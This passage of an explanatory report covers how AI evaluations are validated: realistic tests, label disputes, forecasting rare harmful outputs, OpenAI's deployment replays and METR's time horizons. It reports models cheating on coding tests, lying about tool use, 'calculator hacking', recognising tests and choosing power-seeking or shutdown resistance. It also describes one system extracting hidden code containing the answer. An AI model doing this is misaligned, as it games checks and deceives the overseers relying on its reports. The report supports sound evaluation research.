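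The measured effects of making tests more realistic are so far small or unclear. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated when the tests became more realistic. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more often, but with large error bars. The study could have missed a substantial effect, because with 50 tests in each condition and a cheating rate near one half, only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more would stand out from chance. The target may also have recognised both the crude and the improved tests, and so behaved the same in both.

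After Anthropic made Petri more realistic, it found broadly similar rates of misbehaviour for most targets. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, although they would be expected to take more if they had been behaving well for the test. This was probably because the researchers had hidden the temptations better and some targets overlooked them. Making a test more realistic can therefore also change what it tests, and comparing the rates before and after measures both effects at once.

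The win rate needs validating too, because it comes from an AI judge and depends on which real transcripts that judge sees. Kissane and colleagues compared the cheating tests with 25 of Kissane's own coding sessions, which were more routine than the tests. The judge reads a whole transcript next to a real one, while the model being tested has to decide partway through a single conversation whether it is real. The win rate is probably most useful for comparing two versions of the same test.

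A more thorough approach is to replace the simulated surroundings with real ones. A Petri add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software its users have, with its real system prompt and tools. Meridian Labs developed it with a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. A model still plays the user, but developers can avoid this by replaying real users' conversations.

### When the human labels are in doubt

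All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues say so explicitly, and assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. That is a fair assumption for exam answers, but Anthropic expects reasonable people to disagree about the definition of a dimension such as "misaligned behavior".

Some disagreements over labels are mistakes, as when a tired reader misses one line in a long transcript and would change the label after seeing it. When harm is rare, even a low rate of such mistakes can make a validation misleading. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts are harmful, and that people label all of those correctly but mislabel 2% of the harmless ones. They will label 298 transcripts as harmful. A perfect judge would flag only the 100 that are, so measured against these labels it would appear to have a sensitivity of 34%. A second person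 could find most of these errors by reading every transcript on which the judge and the first label disagree, but would miss any error that the judge and the first reader both made.

Human labels are also less reliable when the reader lacks the knowledge to judge a transcript. Gupta and colleagues found that some of the few large disagreements between Claude Opus 4.1's scores and their own involved highly technical transcripts. In those cases, the judge's score may be the correct one. Developers should check this kind of behaviour against something other than opinion. In the coding tests, for instance, a program can check whether the target altered the file it was told to leave alone.

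The other disagreements that Gupta and colleagues found came from different interpretations of borderline behaviour. More careful reading does not settle these, because the readers disagree about the rule. A majority vote gives every transcript a label, but a judge that matches those labels has only learned how most of one group of readers interpreted the rule.

Developers can still use such labels if they treat the rule as part of the context of use. They should write the rule down, have at least two people apply it independently, and report how often those people agree beyond chance. If the judge agrees with experts at least as often as they agree with one another, a more accurate judge would be hard to recognise. Developers should then clarify the rule or report a rate for each reading of it. If 2% of transcripts are harmful on a narrow reading and 6% on a broad one, the choice between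 the readings matters more than the judge's margin of error, and the people who decide on the release should make that choice.

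## Predicting an AI system's behaviour before release

Even if an AI judge scored every test transcript correctly, the test could still miss rare failures, because it may contain only thousands of prompts while the public may send a popular chatbot billions. If the chatbot gives usable instructions for making a poison once in a million prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts will miss this 99% of the time, but at a billion prompts a day the public would get about 1,000 such answers daily.

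The 3/*n* limit is an upper bound on the rate of such answers, rather than a forecast, and it does not account for differences between prompts. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal 99 times may get a harmful answer the next time. A tester who tries that prompt only once will probably record it as safe.

Rare behaviour would stay hidden even if AI systems never recognised that they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys the separate problem of systems recognising tests.

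### Forecasts from smaller models

Developers were already forecasting some properties of AI systems before they had finished training them. OpenAI could not afford to train GPT-4 several times and compare the results, so it relied on predictions from much smaller models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of the model's final loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that really came next. OpenAI fitted the curve

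*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

to the smaller models. *C* is the amount of computation used in training, and *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as *C* grows. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain however much computation OpenAI used. The smaller models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began and tested it on internal code that was not in the training data. It was very accurate.

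Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do for a user, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve Python programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The method worked for a subset of the problems, which smaller models solved often enough for OpenAI to measure a trend. Other abilities were harder to predict. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones at Hindsight Neglect, a task that involves judging whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

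*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains part of why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. A model's score depends on the probability it gives to the wrong options as well as to the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option 30% and the strongest wrong option 35%. If a larger model raises the right option to 40%, it will answer correctly if the wrong option falls to 30%, but not if it rises to 45%. A forecaster who predicts only the probability of the right option cannot tell whether the larger model will answer correctly.

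None of these forecasts shows how often a released chatbot will do something rare and harmful, because an average over ordinary text hardly changes when a one-in-a-million answer becomes ten times as common.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) look at the most dangerous prompts instead of the average. They call the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*. Even when every answer in an ordinary test was harmless, a developer can estimate *p* by sampling many answers to the same prompt or, if the behaviour is one specific answer, by calculating that answer's probability directly. They forecast the largest *p* among *n* prompts.

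To derive it, they convert each *p* into a score, *x* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises and has no upper limit. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the type called Gumbel. With location *μ* and scale *β*, the chance that a score exceeds *x* is then

1 − exp(−e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*β*))

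For large *x*, the inner term e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*β*) is small. Since 1 − e^(−*ε*) ≈ *ε* for small *ε*, the chance of exceeding *x* is approximately e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*β*). The upper tail of the prompts' own scores has this exponential shape even if the rest of their distribution is not Gumbel.

The worst of *n* prompts should have a score near the level that one prompt in *n* exceeds. Setting the chance equal to 1/*n* and solving for *x* gives *x* = *μ* + *β* ln *n*. By the definition of the score, −ln *p* = e^(−*x*), so

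−ln *p* = e^(−*μ*) · *n*^(−*β*)

The negative logarithm of the largest probability therefore falls as a power of the number of prompts, *n*, so every tenfold increase in *n* multiplies it by the same factor.

This curve is a learned model whose general shape comes from a theorem about maxima. The theorem allows two shapes besides the Gumbel, so using the Gumbel is a hypothesis. Jones and colleagues support it partly by analogy with the curves for loss. Searching through more prompts resembles training a model for longer, and loss also falls roughly as a power of the computation used.

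### From 1,000 prompts to a million

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The negative base-10 logarithm of the probability falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by 2/3. Three more tenfold increases give 4 × (2/3)³ = 1.185, and the forecast for the worst of a million prompts is 10^(−1.185), or about 6.5%. If the second measurement had been 10^(−4.4), the factor would be 4.4/6 and the forecast 1.8%.

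| Number of prompts | Largest probability, case A | Largest probability, case B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 0.43% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 1.8% |

The second measurements differ by a factor of 2.5, and the forecasts for a million prompts differ by a factor of 3.5. The gap is much larger when the developer forecasts how many prompts it will take for one to appear that produces the behaviour half the time. The forecast is about 2.4 billion prompts in case A and about 440 billion in case B, more than 180 times as many. If the public sends a billion prompts a day, such a prompt is forecast to appear on the third day in case A and in the second year in case B.

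A difference of this size between two measurements can easily arise by chance. If the assumed tail is exactly right and the typical worst prompt in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, the worst prompt in a fresh sample of 1,000 will have a probability between about 10^(−4.9) and 10^(−2.4) nine times out of ten. If the figure for 100 prompts stays the same, the forecast for a million could then range from well under 1% to about 70%.

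Jones and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting a line to the ten highest scores instead of two, but they acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which prompts happen to be in the test. Even a perfect curve would leave some uncertainty, because the worst prompt the public sends is also a matter of chance. In case A, that prompt's probability would fall between about 4% and 20% nine times out of ten.

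### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the experiments concerned instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and handling nine biological agents. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts intended to extract the information. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts as the test and up to 90,000 others as a simulated release, so they could compare each forecast with held-out data. They assessed two Claude models and the base models Anthropic had developed them from.

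The baseline method fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test, so it extrapolates from the ordinary prompts to the extreme ones. The table gives each method's typical error as a factor, calculated from the average error on a logarithmic scale.

| Forecast quantity | Extreme-value method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability among the new prompts | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts whose probability exceeds a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
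| Chance of at least one harmful answer if each prompt gets one answer | 19 | 330 |

The extreme-value method is clearly better than the baseline, but its average error, a factor of 47, is large. Its forecasts of the largest probability came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by an average factor of more than 1,000. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 new ones, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the largest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An underestimate makes a system look safer than it is.

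The last row of the table concerns the risk of getting at least one harmful answer across many prompts, which can be high even when the worst prompt's risk is low. If 1,000 prompts each have a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

To save computation, these experiments mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence or of a key word in it, although a real chatbot could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. Forecasts of the largest probability were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with about 3 for assuming that the largest value in the test would not increase. When no test prompt had produced the behaviour half the time but some later prompt did, the forecast predicted this in 75% of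 cases.

They also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts that gave it different jobs and personalities. Forecasts of the largest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. For scores that combined ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. A model's choice between two written options may also be a poor guide to what it would do on a real task.

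The simulated releases were at most about a thousand times the size of the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but they could not check this without running billions of prompts. A forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion extrapolates by a factor of a million.

### Attackers and new users

The derivation assumes that the test prompts and the later ones are independent draws from the same source. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not learn from earlier attempts. A real attacker who receives half an answer can rephrase the question to get the rest, and may find a prompt within 50 attempts that would take millions of random draws to produce. The attacker can also repeat a prompt that rarely works until it succeeds. If the attacker publishes the prompt, thousands of people may copy it, and the later prompts would then no longer be independent.

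A change in users has a similar effect, even when no one intends harm. If a developer tests a chatbot with prompts from office workers and a hospital chain then adopts it, the ten highest scores in the test contain no information about prompts from nurses, however large the sample. Jones and colleagues recommend building the test from past usage or a small trial release, which helps as long as future users resemble past ones.

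The developer also has to define a behaviour before measuring its probability, so the method cannot forecast a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has addressed both problems by giving a new model conversations that users had with an older one. Its researchers described the idea in December 2025. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with that model in March, contains forecasts made this way. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) later compared forecasts for several models with what happened after release.

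The researchers pick a user's message at random from a recent conversation and delete everything after it. The new model then writes the next reply. An AI judge labels the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about the use of a tool, and the share of replies with each label is the forecast. The researchers also run an automated check for kinds of misbehaviour not on the list. After release, they run the same judge on real conversations with the new model.

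Because the same judge labels both sets, some of its errors cancel when the sets are compared. A good match therefore shows that the replay was realistic, but it does not show that the reported rates are correct.

Replays also look much less like tests than traditional evaluations do. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and close to 100% of traditional evaluations as tests, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

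The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The study excluded business customers' conversations, direct calls to the model from outside software, and conversations with attached files, so the validation covers a narrower range of uses than the model has in practice.

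Developers can instead let some members of the public use the new model early. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of traffic from such a trial. Such a trial avoids the errors of a simulation, but it exposes real users to misbehaviour before the developer has measured it.

### What happened after GPT-5.4's release

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The table shows nine of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

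| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts the model's own reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
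| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Stating that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Some of these forecasts were accurate. The replay predicted the rate of lying about tools to within 5%, even though that rate tripled. But calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, was 21 times as common as predicted, because the replay forecast a large fall and the rate more than tripled. Across all 20 categories, 12 forecasts were too low and seven were too high. For disallowed content, such as harassment and hate, eight of the 11 forecasts were too low.

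The simplest baseline assumes that nothing changes and uses GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast. Each forecast's score depends on the probability it gave to the observed counts. The replay scored better than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average (*p* = 0.66). The forecasts registered before release did not beat the baseline either (*p* = 0.64).

Williams and colleagues point out that the replay did better where rates changed most. It beat the old rates in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the other nine. This is encouraging because large changes matter most for a decision about release. But the developer learns which rates changed only after the release. Before then, a large predicted change could be a real warning or an error in the simulation.

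The main result on whether rates would rise or fall has the same limitation. For disallowed content whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases over three releases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of the 13. If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the replays' accuracy would be 64% to almost 100%. When smaller changes are included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual tests in 16.

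Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of predicted and observed rates over three releases, two of them backtests. A high correlation is easy to get here because the rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000, and common behaviours tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the observed rates, while copying the old rates gives 0.87.

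### Why some forecasts were wrong

A replay can mispredict a new model's behaviour because people use the new model for different things or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own past conversations. The rates should have matched those in real use, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the simulation.

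Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software that serves it to the public, which they have since corrected. Tools also caused errors, because a web search in a replay may return different results from the original search.

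A developer can do part of this check before release by replaying the old model. For GPT-5.2, the replay gave 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000, while the observed rate was 56.0. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast in the same proportion would have moved it from 36.5 to 54, closer to the observed 63.4. But this correction is not reliable, because for sexual content it would have lowered a forecast that was already too low.

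OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) still calls the method experimental and warns of "sometimes significant biases". It estimates that about 56 in 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy, before accounting for other safeguards in the product. Given that warning, readers need a range as well as a single number, and one could be calculated from the prediction errors for earlier releases. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5, so half of all outcomes would fall outside a range of 37 to 84 per 100,000.

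### New kinds of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in the ChatGPT conversations from these releases. Their automated check later found it in a replay of GPT-5.1, so the method would have revealed it before release. This is only one success, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the check.

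The check found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new type occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, or one in 35,000, which would be about 20 cases in the sample. The conclusion depends on the check finding every new type that appears at least ten times, and its success with calculator hacking is limited evidence that it does.

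Detecting several kinds of deception also depends on the judge reading the model's written reasoning, which may include a statement that the model does not believe its own answer. If future models leave out such statements, the judge may miss the deception even though the replay will produce the same behaviour.

### Coding agents and outside auditors

A coding agent may take hundreds of steps that read and change files, and a developer cannot let an untested model repeat them on live systems. OpenAI's researchers therefore use another language model to simulate the response to each command. They measured realism by the share of simulated transcripts that a judge mistook for the real one, which was 11.6% in their first version. They then gave the simulator the original transcript, the code as it was at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services. The rate rose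 to 49.5%, almost the ideal 50%, at which the judge does no better than chance.

The researchers used about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees. As a check, they replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 and got rates of misbehaviour similar to those in the original sessions. In tests reported in its system card, GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4 in several categories, for instance by changing code when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this was minor. Serious misbehaviour occurred in 0.01% of replays for both models, and no replay received the judge's highest severity rating. OpenAI has continued to use replays, and many of the misbehaviours it reported for GPT-5.6 occurred in them, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

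Outsiders cannot read OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Replaying WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An outside auditor could use such a replay to notice a large difference between models, but not to confirm a company's reported rate.

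### Behaviours too rare to replay

OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would still occur almost 5,000 times daily. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying a larger share of the conversations likely to cause problems, then correcting the estimate for this selection.

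A developer could also combine the two methods by replaying real conversations as prompts and using the method of Jones and colleagues to extrapolate from the most dangerous of them. Neither paper tests this combination. It would remove one weakness of the extreme-value forecasts, since prompts written by a language model may differ from those of real users. It would not help when a new tool lets people make requests that appear in no earlier conversation. For those, Williams and colleagues still recommend tests that deliberately search for harm.

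## METR's time horizon and the forecasts built on it

OpenAI's replays forecast a few weeks ahead for an AI system that already exists, while other forecasts concern systems that nobody has built yet. The EU Code of Practice, for example, calls for developers to estimate when their systems will reach higher levels of risk. Many public forecasts of this kind extend a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

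METR expresses an AI system's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. It is not how long the system can work alone. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

### Timing people, then testing AI systems

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are short tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 take between one minute and 30 hours, and the other seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems. A program scores every task.

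METR measured how long each task takes by timing professionals with about five years' experience on average. It used the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so attempts of 1 and 4 hours would give 2 hours. If no attempt succeeded, a researcher estimated the time.

Each AI system then tries each task about eight times, and METR fits the curve

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Equivalently, *p* is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between the logarithms of *h* and *t*. This is a learned model with two parameters, *h* and *β*, for each AI system, and success need not depend on human time in this way.

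METR calculates the interval by redrawing the data 10,000 times, choosing families of similar tasks at random, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refitting the curve each time. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 289 minutes, with a 95% interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The interval allows for a different selection of similar tasks, but not for the possibility that all such tasks are a poor guide to real work.

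A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's human testers had a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours by the same measure, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because the payment scheme rewarded testers for giving up early. They are probably right, but the figure still means that an AI system with an eight-hour horizon is not equivalent to one of these testers working for eight hours.

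In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1, with 228 tasks. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, which narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 to 170–729 minutes, around a new estimate of 320 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while that for the original GPT-4 fell by 35%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days, although the AI systems had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

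### From 50% to 99%

METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80%, and together these determine the slope. Solving the curve for *t* gives

*t* = *h* · (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives time horizons of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. At 80%, the expression in brackets is 1/4, so *β* = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 0.585. Multiplying by ln 2 gives a slope of 0.41 per doubling, so halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5.

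At 99%, the expression in brackets is 1/99, and the same curve gives 289 × (1/99)^1.71 = 0.11 minutes, or about 7 seconds.

That figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. Philosopher Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different shape, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. The chance of success then halves with each additional 289 minutes of task length, as in radioactive decay. The table compares the two curves, both with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes.

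| Required chance of success | METR's logistic curve | Half-life curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 min | 289 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 93 min |
| 90% | 6.7 min | 44 min |
| 95% | 1.9 min | 21 min |
| 99% | 7 s | 4.2 min |

At a 99% success rate, the time horizons given by the curves differ by a factor of 37. The 27-minute horizon at 80% comes from METR's fitted curve, so it cannot be used to tell which shape is right.

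More data on short tasks would help, but a lot would be needed. By the rule for tests without failures, confirming a 99% success rate takes 299 independent trials, all successful. The original suite has 66 tasks of 30 seconds or less, and eight attempts at the same task are not eight independent trials. Faulty tasks are another problem, because if one task in a hundred has a broken scoring program, a perfect AI system will appear to succeed 99% of the time. A system that fails 2% of even trivial tasks has no 99% horizon.

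METR gives these difficulties as reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. It expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar, because the 50% and 80% trends resemble each other. That is a reasonable guess about how fast the 99% horizon is growing, but the length of that horizon is still unknown.

How much this matters depends on the safety question. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph of 50% success "does not address reliable performance". The objection is strong if a company wants to let an AI agent run a power station's safety checks unsupervised, because the agent would need to succeed far more than 99% of the time and METR's data contain almost no evidence at that level. The objection is much weaker for misuse, because a criminal who can try repeatedly to break into a network may be satisfied with a tool that works half the time.

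### Better performance, lower horizon

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly penalised steep slopes, which made all the curves too shallow. For a strong AI system, whose 50% point lies near the longest tasks, a shallower curve reaches 50% later, giving a longer horizon. Correcting the mistake lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, as METR (2026) explained in a note on its modelling assumptions. The penalty had also shortened the 80% horizons. The slope of 0.41 for Claude Opus 4.5 predates the correction, which is another reason to distrust the 7-second figure.

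METR then tried other reasonable ways of analysing the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In one experiment, it changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten it, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

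| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard, after the correction | 12 h |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 h |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 h |
| Human times capped at 8 hours | 10 to 11 h |
| Allowing for errors in the human times | about 8 h, very uncertain |

The last two rows apply METR's typical percentage reductions for recent systems. All of these values lie within the original interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

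There is more reason to doubt the human times than the curve. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 and relied on estimates for the rest. These 31 tasks largely determine the horizons of the strongest AI systems, so in the terms of NASA's standard, the input pedigree is weakest for the results of most interest.

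The direction of the error is unclear. Kwa and colleagues expect long tasks to take people longer than the recorded times, because the times exclude everyone who gave up. According to the March note, the opposite is likely, because when measurements are noisy, the longest recorded times tend to be overestimates. Timing more people on the long tasks would reduce the second problem but not the first.

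In another METR note, from January (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors says that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. The press and the forecasters have mostly used the point estimates anyway.

### Three horizons for one AI system

By February 2026, METR (2026) was calling the expanded suite "nearly saturated". No task was longer than 30 hours, and the strongest systems could do most of the hard ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

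GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI system that METR (2026) evaluated in June, raised a different problem. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon then depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
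| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as success | over 270 h | not given |

Counting a cheat as a failure measures how often the system does the task as instructed. Counting it as a success measures how often the system gets a result past the scoring program, which could matter to someone who wants to know whether it could get past other automatic checks. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

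METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading systems, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend. But if evaluators use the trend to judge what a new system can do, they cannot also use that system as an independent test of whether the trend has continued.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. AI systems did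 worse on tasks that need judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

### Extending the line

To forecast the time horizon, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Extending the line gave a central estimate of mid-2029 for a horizon of one month of human work, or 167 hours.

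The doubling time affects such a forecast far more than the starting horizon does. Kwa and colleagues calculate this for a forecast that starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and assumes a doubling time of 218 days. If the true horizon were half as long, the forecast date would be 0.6 years later. If each doubling took twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later. An error that affects all the AI systems equally, such as tasks that are all too easy, therefore does less harm to the forecast, because it changes the estimated horizons but not the doubling time.

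But the slope depends on which years the forecaster includes in the trend. In version 1.1, the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, models would reach a one-month horizon in July 2028, September 2027 or February 2027, respectively. The 2024 trend is based on few systems over a short period, while the 2019 trend is fitted partly to systems that could barely write code.

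*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives one reason to distrust the faster trend lines. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and estimated the relationship between task difficulty and human completion time from the data, instead of assuming a straight line. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases on METR's chart. Leading systems moved through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from the tasks rather than faster progress. Their curves also predicted success on held-out data better than METR's did. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizon has grown exponentially.

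### Clean tasks and ordinary work

All the original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and a single mistake has serious consequences in only a few. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, both because of these features and because METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

METR has partly tested the first objection. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a resource that can run out. Each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, but success rates rose equally fast on messier and cleaner tasks. This supports the measured growth in time horizons more than their absolute length. It also provides little evidence about very messy work, because no task scored above 8 out of 16,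 and Kwa and colleagues would give "write a good research paper" at least 9.

METR also gave outside contractors a few real problems from its own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, so a task that takes an outsider eight hours might take a maintainer one.

AI companies have recently published results from their own work. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long. If the companies' times refer to experienced staff, the difference between insiders and outsiders could explain a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a factor of about 2 to 7 unexplained at OpenAI. Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Researchers also choose which tasks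 to hand over, and if they hand over harder ones as the systems improve, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the systems' ability.

These figures still come closer to the conditions of real use than anything in METR's original suite. They are the more relevant referent data for a forecast of automated AI research, even though outsiders cannot check how the companies selected them.

### The model behind AI 2027

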